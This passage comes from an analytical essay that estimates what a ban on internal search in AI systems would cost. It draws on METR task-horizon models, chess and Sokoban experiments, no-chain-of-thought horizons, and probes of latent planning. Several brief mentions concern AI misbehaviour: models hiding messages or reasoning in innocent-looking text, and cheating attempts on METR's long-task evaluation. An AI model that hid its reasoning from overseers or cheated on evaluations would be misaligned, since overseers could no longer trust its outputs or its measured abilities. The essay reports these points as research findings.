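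Each table may therefore apply to a different kind of company. A company giving an agent more and more of the same work should expect something like the half-life figures. A company choosing among many different projects will find some that are easy for their length, where a restricted system can still succeed.

### How steep the curve is

The slope *b* determines how much a given reduction in the horizon lowers the success rate. It can be calculated from the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, which equals 4^(1/b). METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so *b* lies between 0.77 and 1. On the newer task set, the fits for ten strong models in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* imply values from 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.01 for Gemini 3 Pro. With *b* = 0.6, halving the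 horizon divides the odds of success by only 1.5, and the restricted system succeeds on 40% of ten-hour tasks, compared with 33% when *b* = 1.

These slopes are probably too shallow. METR explains that a logistic curve allows for almost no failures on very short tasks, so when models do fail some of them, the whole fitted curve becomes flatter. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's runs on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Errors in the human completion times also flatten the curve.

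Real variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length also flattens METR's curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tries to separate out this variation. The slope is steeper for a task of average difficulty than for a random task of that length. A fixed penalty factor therefore lowers the success rate more on an average task near the system's limit than METR's curve suggests, and less on tasks that are unusually easy or hard for their length.

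Outside software, success may hardly depend on task length. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate language models' output on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. The log-odds that the output needed no edits fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human, which makes *b* about 0.12. If a ban halved the horizon on such tasks, a 60% success rate would fall to 58%.

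The horizon factor is a poor measure on a curve this flat, because a loss of only ten points, from 60% to 50%, would correspond to a horizon about 32 times shorter. The lag is easier to interpret. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, so a factor of 32, or five doublings, corresponds to a lag of a little over a year. This agrees with their finding that success rates rose by 8 to 10 points a year.

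In their data, models with more than 100 billion parameters outperformed smaller ones mostly on short tasks, and this advantage faded on long ones. A weaker system therefore does not have to fall further behind as tasks lengthen, though lacking search may well affect performance differently from being smaller.

### A fixed factor is a fixed lag

At any one date, a fixed horizon factor lowers success rates more on ten-hour tasks than on one-hour tasks, but the loss on a task of a given length can shrink as horizons grow. Suppose both horizons grow sixteenfold, from 10 and 5 hours to 160 and 80, which takes about 17 months at the 131 days per doubling that METR measured from 2023 onwards. The factor is still two, but in the half-life model the success rates on a ten-hour task rise from 50% and 25% to 96% and 92%, so the gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 4. The logistic form with *b*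 = 1 gives 94% and 89% at the longer horizons.

The restricted system still fails about twice as often, and progress shared by both systems doesn't change that ratio. The difference hardly matters to a company that can check and repeat the work, but it matters more where each failure has serious consequences. In Ord's model the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so the unrestricted system could handle tasks of roughly 2.3 hours with 99% reliability, and the restricted one tasks of roughly 1.2 hours.

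On the longest tasks that unrestricted systems can do at the time, the cost of a fixed factor neither rises nor falls. A task as long as the unrestricted horizon always gives 50% against 25% in the half-life model, whether that horizon is ten hours or a thousand. The restricted system reaches the same horizon later, after a delay of

lag = log₂(r) × doubling time.

Ord used the same conversion for reliability. METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is two doublings, or 14 months at the seven-month doubling time METR then reported. For a penalty, METR's three estimates of the doubling time give these lags:

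| Horizon shrinks by a factor of | 196 days (2019–2025) | 131 days (since 2023) | 89 days (since 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 months | 4.3 months | 2.9 months |
| 4 | 12.9 months | 8.6 months | 5.8 months |
| 10 | 21.4 months | 14.3 months | 9.7 months |

If the factor is the same at 50% and 80% success, the choice of success rate makes little difference to the lag, because METR's original paper found similar doubling times for the two horizons, 207 and 204 days respectively. Faster progress shortens the lag. However, the gap between the restricted and unrestricted systems' horizons grows from 5 hours to 80 over the same four doublings. A chart of these horizons would show the restricted system falling further behind on a linear axis but two parallel lines on a logarithmic one.

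As companies move to longer tasks, a penalty that cuts the horizon by a fixed factor causes a larger loss only if task length grows faster than the horizon. If companies want one-hour tasks when the unrestricted horizon is ten hours, and later want 160-hour tasks when that horizon is 160 hours, the loss in the half-life model rises from 6 percentage points to 25. If the tasks stay at a tenth of the horizon, the loss stays at 6 points.

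A lag can also be converted roughly into the extra computation needed to make it up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the training computation needed for a given level of capability fell about tenfold a year, taking the median estimate. At that rate, 131 days of better methods are equivalent to about 2.3 times the computation. Companies also enlarged their training runs during those days, so making up the whole lag with computation alone would take more. The individual estimates range from twofold to 400-fold a year, which would put the multiplier anywhere from 1.3 to 8.6, and the study describes the method as quite unreliable.

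### When the gap widens

For the lag to grow, the restricted system's horizon has to grow more slowly than the unrestricted one. If the doubling times are *D*ᵤ and *D*ᵣ, a factor that starts at *r*₀ becomes, after time *t*,

r = r₀ × 2^(t/Dᵤ − t/Dᵣ).

Suppose the unrestricted horizon doubles every four months and the restricted one doubles once a year. Each year the first grows eightfold and the second twofold, so the ratio between them grows fourfold. The last column uses the half-life model.

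| Year | Unrestricted horizon | Restricted horizon | Factor | Lag | Success on a ten-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 5 hours | 2 | 4 months | 50% against 25% |
| 1 | 80 hours | 10 hours | 8 | 12 months | 92% against 50% |
| 2 | 640 hours | 20 hours | 32 | 20 months | 99% against 71% |
| 3 | 5,120 hours | 40 hours | 128 | 28 months | 99.9% against 84% |

Even here, the loss on a ten-hour task grows at first and then shrinks. The damage is concentrated in tasks as long as the current unrestricted horizon, where restricted success falls within a year from 25% to 0.4% in the half-life model, or from 33% to 11% on the logistic curve with *b* = 1. The objection to the ban depends on this situation, which arises only if the growth rates differ. No comparison at a single date can reveal that difference.

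Ord's model suggests one way it could come about. If the ban doubles every risk of failure, the restricted horizon is always half the unrestricted one, and general progress helps both systems in proportion. But the ban might instead add failures of its own, at a rate that general progress does not reduce. Suppose those failures alone would give a half-life of ten hours. Failure rates add up, so

1/Hᵣ = 1/Hᵤ + 1/10,

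where *H*ᵤ and *H*ᵣ are the unrestricted and restricted horizons in hours. When the unrestricted horizon is 10 hours, the restricted one is 5, exactly as if the ban had doubled every risk. When the unrestricted horizon reaches 40 hours, the restricted one is only 8, and at 160 it is 9.4. It never gets to 10. Failures of this kind would occur if long tasks regularly contained steps that need search inside a forward pass, and if written reasoning and outside planners could not replace it however much they improved.

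A widening factor would not prove that this was happening. If two systems had a constant difference in ability, the gap between them would still seem to widen as the stronger one crossed the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, and then narrow once the weaker one had crossed it too.

Slow divergence would also be hard to detect. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, and if two horizons grew at those two rates, the ratio between them would increase by a factor of 2.2 every year. Testing both systems on the same tasks would cancel some of that error, but researchers would still need several generations of restricted systems to distinguish a constant factor from a growing one.

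## What removing search has cost in games and puzzles

Researchers can turn off a chess engine's search program and measure how much worse it plays, which they cannot do with search inside a language model. Games therefore give the most direct evidence on the first two premises of the argument against the ban, that removing planning hurts performance only a little on short tasks and more on longer ones. But most of this evidence concerns outside planners, which the ban allows. A modern chess engine typically combines a neural network that judges positions with an ordinary program that uses those judgments to search through continuations. Turning off the program leaves the network intact, along with any look-ahead it has learned to do within a forward pass. Only a few experiments have disrupted that internal look-ahead.

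### Chess networks without their search program

DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero learned chess by playing against themselves. Each has a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. A Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore continuations. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested the full engines and the networks alone in one tournament and on 10,000 chess puzzles. The tournament ratings are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about one point from eleven games.

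| Engine and measure | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, rating | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, rating | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Without search, AlphaZero's policy network rates 693 Elo points below the full engine, so it would be expected to score about 2% against it. Leela's rates 566 points below its full engine, for an expected score of about 4%. On puzzles, whether Leela, the stronger engine, relies less on search depends on how the loss is measured. Removing search lowers the share of puzzles solved by 11 percentage points for Leela and 39.5 for AlphaZero, but it multiplies the number of failed puzzles by 28 for Leela and by ten for AlphaZero.

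The full engines use far more computation per move, so the systems being compared differ in more than search. AlphaZero took 293 milliseconds per move with search and 4.5 with the policy network alone. The value networks also get some help from a small outside program, which tries every legal move and picks the one that leads to the position the network rates highest.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to play without search from the start. They used Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine, to score 15.3 billion moves from ten million human games, then trained a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, to predict the scores. With 270 million parameters, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. In the tournament it rated 2,299, about 410 points below the version of Stockfish that scored its training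 moves.

The transformer rated only 2,299 against other programs online. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that ratings earned against people and against programs may not share a common scale. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that in most of its losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game the transformer captured a pawn with its bishop and lost a piece to a simple pawn advance. It also tends to sacrifice material for an attack, which works well against people but badly against engines that calculate the refutation. Removing look-ahead therefore does more harm when the environment reliably punishes mistakes.

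The transformer also had trouble in positions it was winning easily. Several moves would score near 100%, and because it had no memory of its earlier moves, it could switch back and forth between different ways to win. Each extra move brought another small chance of an error, and it sometimes drew or lost. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, which added a small amount of planning from outside the model.

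Networks without a search program have improved since. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team describe a network that recognized a fortress, a defensive setup the stronger side cannot break, and found the only move that held the draw. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's newer networks of similar size outperform theirs with less computation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) continues the approach with Stockfish 17 as the teacher.

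### Buying back search with training

More training can make up for less search. Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He then varied the size of their search during play on a 9×9 board, from one position to 512. For every tenfold increase in training computation, a player could cut its search about fifteenfold and remain equally strong, down to the minimum of one position.

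Jones's exchange rate between search and training gives the penalty as *C′*/*C*, the factor by which training computation must increase to make up for the lack of search. His players normally searched 64 positions per move. At his exchange rate, a player without search would need about 34 times the training computation to match them, and about 200 times to match a player that searched 512 positions. The penalty therefore grows with the amount of search a competitor uses, at least until play is perfect and more search doesn't help.

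Jones also varied the size of the problem, which is rare in this literature. The training computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size, or about 118,000-fold from 3×3 to 9×9. But every player used the same 64-position search, so the increase shows how much harder Hex becomes on larger boards, not how much more a player would lose without search. Jones reported the exchange rate only for the 9×9 board. Measuring it at every size would have tested the second premise far more directly.

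### Planning to learn and planning to act

A developer can also use search during training and remove it afterwards. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied the effects of search during and after training separately in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of how a game works. The eight tasks were Go on a 9×9 board, the puzzle Sokoban, three video games and three simulated bodies to control. In the table, 0% is the performance of an untrained network and 100% is that of the full system.

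| Where MuZero used its full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead during training) | 46.7% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Only to compute what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search comes from using it in training. Removing search only from the final test lowers the median score by about 10%, whereas removing it from training as well lowers the score by more than half. Even shallow search is useful in training, as players trained with trees only two steps deep did reasonably well even in Go and Sokoban.

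In the final test, only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, in which the player must swing a two-part pendulum upright, gained strongly from search while acting. Hamrick and colleagues had included the video games *Ms. Pacman* and *Hero* because people commonly think they require coordinated behavior over a long time, but search while acting added little there. Evidently, a need for long-term coordination does not by itself make this kind of search valuable.

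MuZero is a borderline case for the ban. Its tree search is ordinary code, but the network generates each position in the tree as a list of numbers that a person cannot read as a board position. A developer who allowed outside planners because people can inspect them might not want to allow this one.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

None of these experiments removed look-ahead from the network itself. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Leela's policy network looks ahead at all. The study began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the network could solve but a smaller version could not. Each puzzle has a single winning move, then the opponent's reply and a second move by the first player. The network chooses its move in one forward pass of 15 layers, and each layer holds a separate set of numbers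 for each of the 64 squares.

Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle, then on a slightly altered board where it preferred a different move. They copied the numbers for one square from the second run into the first and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the winning move. The square where the follow-up move would land had an unusually large effect, although nothing had happened there yet. Copying its numbers in layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. Apart from the squares directly involved in the first move or the alteration, the most influential other square reduced the log-odds by an average of 0.55.

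They also disabled specific connections. One attention weight, among about 1.5 million, often carries information from the follow-up's square back to the square of the first move. Setting it to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, they reduced the log-odds by at least that much by blocking the connections the network uses to work out what the moved piece could do after the follow-up.

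This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead, but it doesn't measure how much weaker a network would be without look-ahead. Cutting connections in a trained network shows how much that network relies on them. A network trained without look-ahead might have learned better rules of thumb instead. The experiment also can't show whether look-ahead matters more on hard positions, because Jenner and colleagues deliberately left out the easy ones. They tested look-ahead along only one line of play, and they reserve the word "search" for comparing several.

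Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that a chess network considers multiple sequences of moves, with signs that it compares them. The network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly from position to position.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. It plays at a rating of 1,117 after layer 11 and 2,268 after the last layer. Its success on puzzles also rises fastest in the late layers, and on harder puzzles it rises up to 24.8 times as fast there as in the middle layers. The attention weight that Jenner and colleagues disabled is in layer 12, so these results fit the idea that look-ahead contributes most on hard positions. But stopping early also removes the other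 work that the late layers do.

Some of the network's other computation interferes with look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output was a different, usually quieter move. In 87% of these puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice. The signs of look-ahead were all present, and when the researchers adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Removing look-ahead would not make the bare network do worse on such positions, since it already plays the wrong move.

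The network's look-ahead could still matter to the full engine. Given enough time, Leela's search program finds the winning move in these puzzles, but it first explores moves the network rates as more likely. In one puzzle, disabling the single attention weight reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, which would probably make the search slower to find it. An outside planner can correct a network's poor first choice with extra computation, but none of these experiments tested how well it could do so for a network that had lost all its look-ahead.

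### Plans inside Sokoban players

Better evidence of full internal search comes from Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network by reward alone, with no built-in planning procedure. The network was recurrent, meaning it carried intermediate results from one step to the next, and it solved 99% of ordinary test levels.

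Researchers could not remove the planning from a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, but they could give it more time to plan. When they forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network did not improve. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network had learned to give itself this extra time by pacing in circles before it began. They could also use its internal activations to predict its actions about 50 steps ahead.

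Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that changing these internal plans changes what the network does. During training, the plans appeared at the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra computation. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism. For each direction, the network keeps a map of where it will push a box that way. It extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and puts negative values at obstacles. Bush and colleagues compare the process to a search that runs from both ends and follows many paths at once.

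Guez and colleagues also trained a smaller version of their network, with one layer and one round of computation per step instead of three of each. This is about as close as the Sokoban work comes to comparing a restricted system with an unrestricted one. Both networks trained on levels with four boxes. On levels with seven, the larger network's performance dropped by 3.5% and the smaller one's by 18.5%. With only 10,000 training levels, the larger network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the smaller one did 33.5 points worse. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' model, in which search is most valuable in unfamiliar situations. But the larger network had more parameters and about three times the computation, so its advantage may not all come from planning. Adding boxes also makes a level both longer and more complicated, and the experiment cannot separate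 the two effects.

Outside search also helped more on hard levels. The best network solved 80% of the hardest set in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94%, but took ten hours. On ordinary levels, where a network already solves 99%, no search could add more than one percentage point. This contrast is partly an artifact, because Guez and colleagues built the hardest set from levels that a similar network had failed ten times.

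### Does training select for search?

If training rarely produces internal search, then banning it should reduce performance little. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that training rarely does. Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues expected training to favor search partly because a short search routine can replace a very long list of answers. The essay objects that training selects for the best result within fixed limits on computation and memory, such as 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results, rather than for the shortest program. Evaluating each candidate plan uses computation and memory that the network could have used for better rules of thumb. Programmers like search because it is easy to write, but a network with billions of parameters has plenty of room for a long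 program.

The essay allows an exception for problems with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Sokoban is one such problem, so the plans found there do not refute the essay. Chess is harder to reconcile with it. In the comments, the essay's author expected that AlphaZero's policy network does not search, but admitted some confusion because the network learns to imitate the results of a search. The findings about Leela's very similar network count against that guess. Still, Leela's network follows a few lines for up to seven moves, which is very different from evaluating thousands of positions.

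The fixed budget seems to matter. Ruoss and colleagues trained chess transformers with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. The network with two layers solved 55% of puzzles and the one with four solved 41%, while those with eight and 16 solved about 80%. Using 32 layers brought no further improvement. More layers let a network perform more steps in sequence, which search requires, but many other computations require them too.

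John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of AI agents, objects to the essay's definition of search. He defines search as any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good plan, and he considers listing candidates and evaluating each one the crudest version. People solving hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, which the essay's author would call "not very search-like". How much a ban on search would remove depends greatly on the definition. A ban on evaluating long lists of candidates might remove little of what training produces, while a ban on Wentworth's kind of search would remove much of what makes a system useful on unfamiliar problems.

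Another commenter expected networks to learn both search and rules of thumb, with many rules guiding a short, efficient search. Researchers later found something close to this in Leela. A further reply argued that training favors simple behaviors because they correspond to more of the possible parameter settings, so training from a random start is more likely to reach one. The essay's author answered that training favors functions that are small by a certain mathematical measure, and that these need not have short descriptions. Neither side had evidence from large networks to settle this.

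### Why deep games say little about long tasks

Chess, Go and Sokoban support the claim that search helps more when a good move depends on what happens many moves later. They are much weaker evidence that it helps more on longer tasks. A chess game may last dozens of moves, but apart from a few rules about repetition and castling, everything that matters for the next move is on the board. A player without search faces the same kind of problem at move 40 as at move 10. A longer game gives it more chances to blunder, as in the half-life model, but it doesn't need to look further ahead on any one move. In a month-long project, by contrast, much of what matters is in earlier decisions that the worker has to remember or look up.

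A network's layers also limit how far it can look ahead in one forward pass. If a task needs plans far deeper than that, even an unrestricted language model has to work them out in writing or with an outside planner, and the ban permits both. The advantage of internal search on each step could then stop growing once tasks exceed a certain depth. This is only an inference from how the networks work, and no game experiment has tested it.

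Games also make outside planning unusually easy. A chess program can compute exactly what position each move will lead to, but nobody has an exact simulator of a business negotiation or a research project. Results from Hamrick and colleagues suggest that this difference matters. When they gave MuZero up to 625 simulations per move using its own learned model, far more than in training, its median score fell by 4.7 percentage points, possibly because errors in the model accumulated. In unfamiliar Pac-Man mazes, search with the learned model began to hurt performance beyond 125 simulations, while search with an exact simulator did so only at 3,125. If long real-world tasks require long plans and the available models of the world are poor, outside planners may become less able to replace internal search as tasks lengthen. But internal search would also rely on an imperfect model, so removing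 it would hurt performance more on longer tasks only if the network's internal model were better than the outside planner's.

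## Language models with and without written reasoning

Researchers can measure how much worse a language model does when it must answer at once, without written reasoning. The ban on internal planning would instead keep the written reasoning and remove internal search. The tests still show how much performance drops when all deliberation is forbidden, and they indicate how much a model can work out before it writes anything. Other experiments look inside models for signs that they plan ahead as they write.

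### Three minutes without writing

The broadest test is Ward, Gould and Woodruff's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). It extends earlier research by Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author. The team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering math, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related subjects such as hiding messages in text. For each benchmark, they chose prompts and output formats that stopped the model from writing any reasoning before its answer.

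The human time for a question is the average time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper, without a language model. Some benchmarks already included these times, and for others the team ran small trials. For the rest, they had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the times after showing it real examples. They then fitted the same kind of logistic curve that METR used.

GPT-5.5 has a 50% horizon of about three minutes under these conditions. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. The doubling time stayed roughly the same when Ward and colleagues used only questions with measured human times, left out any one model, or added longer answers and tasks with several turns. It ranged from 246 to 387 days for individual subjects.

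They also measured difficulty without using human times. They gave each question eight times to o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and took the fewest reasoning tokens in any successful attempt as the question's difficulty. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-5.5 has a 50% success rate on questions that take o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. This second horizon, measured in o3-mini's tokens, doubles every 437 days.

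Not all of that is reasoning, since some of the questions test factual recall. But Ward and colleagues regard three minutes as a lower bound on what a model can do without visible reasoning. Answering at once may be unnatural for a model that normally reasons first, and a model could learn to hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text.

### The gap to models that may write and act

When models can write out their reasoning, use tools and react to the results, their horizons are hours long. Lee gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, which is 240 times the three-minute horizon without written reasoning. The ratio was much smaller a few years ago. If the horizon without written reasoning doubled every 373 days, it would have been about 23 seconds three years before it reached three minutes. GPT-4's horizon in METR's tests was 3.5 minutes in early 2023, roughly nine times as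 long.

How fast the ratio grows depends on which doubling times one compares. The table shows its yearly growth factor. The calculations use METR's three doubling-time estimates for models with reasoning and tools, and the middle and both ends of the interval for models without written reasoning.

| Doubling time with reasoning and tools | Unwritten horizon doubles every 167 days | Every 373 days | Every 691 days |
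|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (2019–2025) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 3.8 | 8.7 | 12 |

With the 131-day estimate, the ratio grows 3.5-fold a year and doubles about every 200 days. But the 373-day figure averages over the whole period since 2019. METR's estimate for nearly the same period is 196 days. With that estimate, the ratio grows only 1.8-fold a year, and at the fast end of the interval it shrinks. Ward and colleagues say that the two trends separate after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning. METR's results are consistent with this. Lee lists GPT-4 at 4 minutes and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released less than two years later, at 40 minutes. But o1 probably also differed from GPT-4 in other ways.

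The size of the ratio is even less certain than its growth. METR's tasks are mostly software work that allows trial and error, while the other test consists largely of questions the model must answer in one go. Removing written reasoning therefore accounts for only part of the difference between three minutes and 12 hours. Tools and repeated attempts account for some of the rest. The human times were also obtained differently. METR times professionals who have roughly the same tools as the AI. In the other test, people had a calculator and paper, and for some benchmarks a language model estimated how long people would need.

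METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 would by itself put the ratio anywhere from about 100 to 1,300. The ratio can also depend heavily on scoring. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon of the next OpenAI model after GPT-5.5 is 11.3 hours if METR counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure. Dividing these horizons by three minutes would give ratios of 226 and more than 5,400. The direction of the trend is much better established than any of these numbers.

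### A long sum with the plan provided

A cleaner comparison uses one task and varies only the amount of writing. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave the model a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The task needs no planning, because the list of words is the plan and the model only has to carry it out.

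Without written reasoning, none of the four large models tested could give the correct total for more than six words in one turn at least 80% of the time. With written reasoning, models could do so for hundreds or thousands of words.

| Model | Written reasoning | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | fewer than 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 120 |
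| Grok 4 | Yes | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 432 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 2,176 |

DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, so those two rows give the fairest comparison, and they differ by a factor of at least 25. Much of that difference probably comes from R1 being able to write down each subtotal, which the ban would still allow. Poor planning cannot explain it, because the plan was in the question.

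A network could in principle look up and add all the numbers in parallel, and Sinha and colleagues point out that training on the task might change the results. Tasks where each step depends on the previous one leave less room for such shortcuts.

The same study also explains why small differences in accuracy matter so much on long tasks. Its formula is Ord's half-life model with steps in place of minutes. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* can complete, with probability *s*, about *H* steps, where

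H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5% the figure is 138 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. On a test of single steps, these three models would score almost the same. A restriction that lowered accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99.8% would halve the number of steps the model has an even chance of completing.

Real models did worse than the formula because their accuracy fell as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues gave the models one word per turn, most of those without written reasoning were nearly perfect on the first step. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time, which corresponds to an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per step.

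Accuracy declined partly because the model had a growing amount of text to process. To look for other causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy on turn 100. The model made more new mistakes when more of the earlier answers were wrong. Larger models coped better with long text, but not with their own mistakes. Earlier mistakes may lead to new ones because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list with many errors is likely to have more.

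Written reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. If the ban on internal search causes extra mistakes, those might lead to more mistakes without written reasoning, but a restricted model that reasons in writing would keep at least this protection.

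### How far ahead a model plans as it writes

If a model plans text before writing it, the numbers inside the network should contain information about text it has not written yet. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small program that learns to predict something about the later text from the network's numbers at a single token. In *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), probes for ordinary prose became less accurate the further ahead they had to predict. For the eighth token ahead, they did no better than a guess based on how common each token is.

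*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports a similar decline when models generate random samples. But later samples became much easier to predict as more accumulated. The internal numbers eventually accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in future tokens in a Llama model and almost all of it in a Qwen model. A model can therefore follow a consistent course because of what it has already written, even if it had not planned one at the start.

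Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed models in the middle of their written reasoning on 12 kinds of task. In one task, the model works through a list in writing to determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times. At each point, the researchers tested whether the probe could predict the final answer. For a model they had trained on these tasks, the probe performed as follows.

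| Point in the written count | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| Three digits still to count | 49% |
| Two digits still to count | 51% |
| One digit still to count | 51% |
| All digits counted | 97% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model seems to have held no information about the answer until it had counted the last digit. In another task, the model had to determine whether two points in a network of arrows were connected. Again, the answer became readable only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

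On questions of common sense or general knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rough impression rather than a plan, because these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the same model gave when told to answer at once. They also used probes to predict the next eight tokens. The correct token was among a probe's five best guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens and less often for later ones, except in tasks whose written solutions follow a regular pattern. The early numbers also did not reliably indicate how long the reasoning would be.

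These results are good evidence against a complete hidden solution, but weaker evidence against a hidden plan. To count digits, a model only needs a plan to go through the list, which it can form without knowing the answer. A plan for a research project might likewise consist of a few general intentions that do not determine any particular word. Probes can also miss information encoded in a form they cannot decode.

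A probe can also mislead by finding information that the model does not use. Ma and Rui tested this with rhyming couplets. Given the first line, a model has to write a second line that rhymes with it, and the rhyming word comes about eight tokens later on average. At the line break, the researchers' probes could predict the rhyme in the largest models of all three families they studied. They then replaced the model's activations at the line break with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of completions, so this model was using the information that the probe had found. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the new rhyme almost never appeared, because these models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they needed it.

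Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They count an internal representation of a future word as planning only if it causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. In their simplest example, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To choose "an" instead of "a", it must already represent the noun. Of the five Qwen-3 models they studied in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. When they suppressed its representation of the noun, it chose the wrong article more often.

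Looking one word ahead like this falls far short of comparing plans. On couplets, the larger models could carry a rhyme forward to the end of the second line, but Hanna and Ameisen found no strong sign that they prepared the rest of the line for it. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, planning several tokens ahead was rare. They mention that Lindsey and colleagues found more planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represented the word "rabbit" early on and wrote a line that led up to it.

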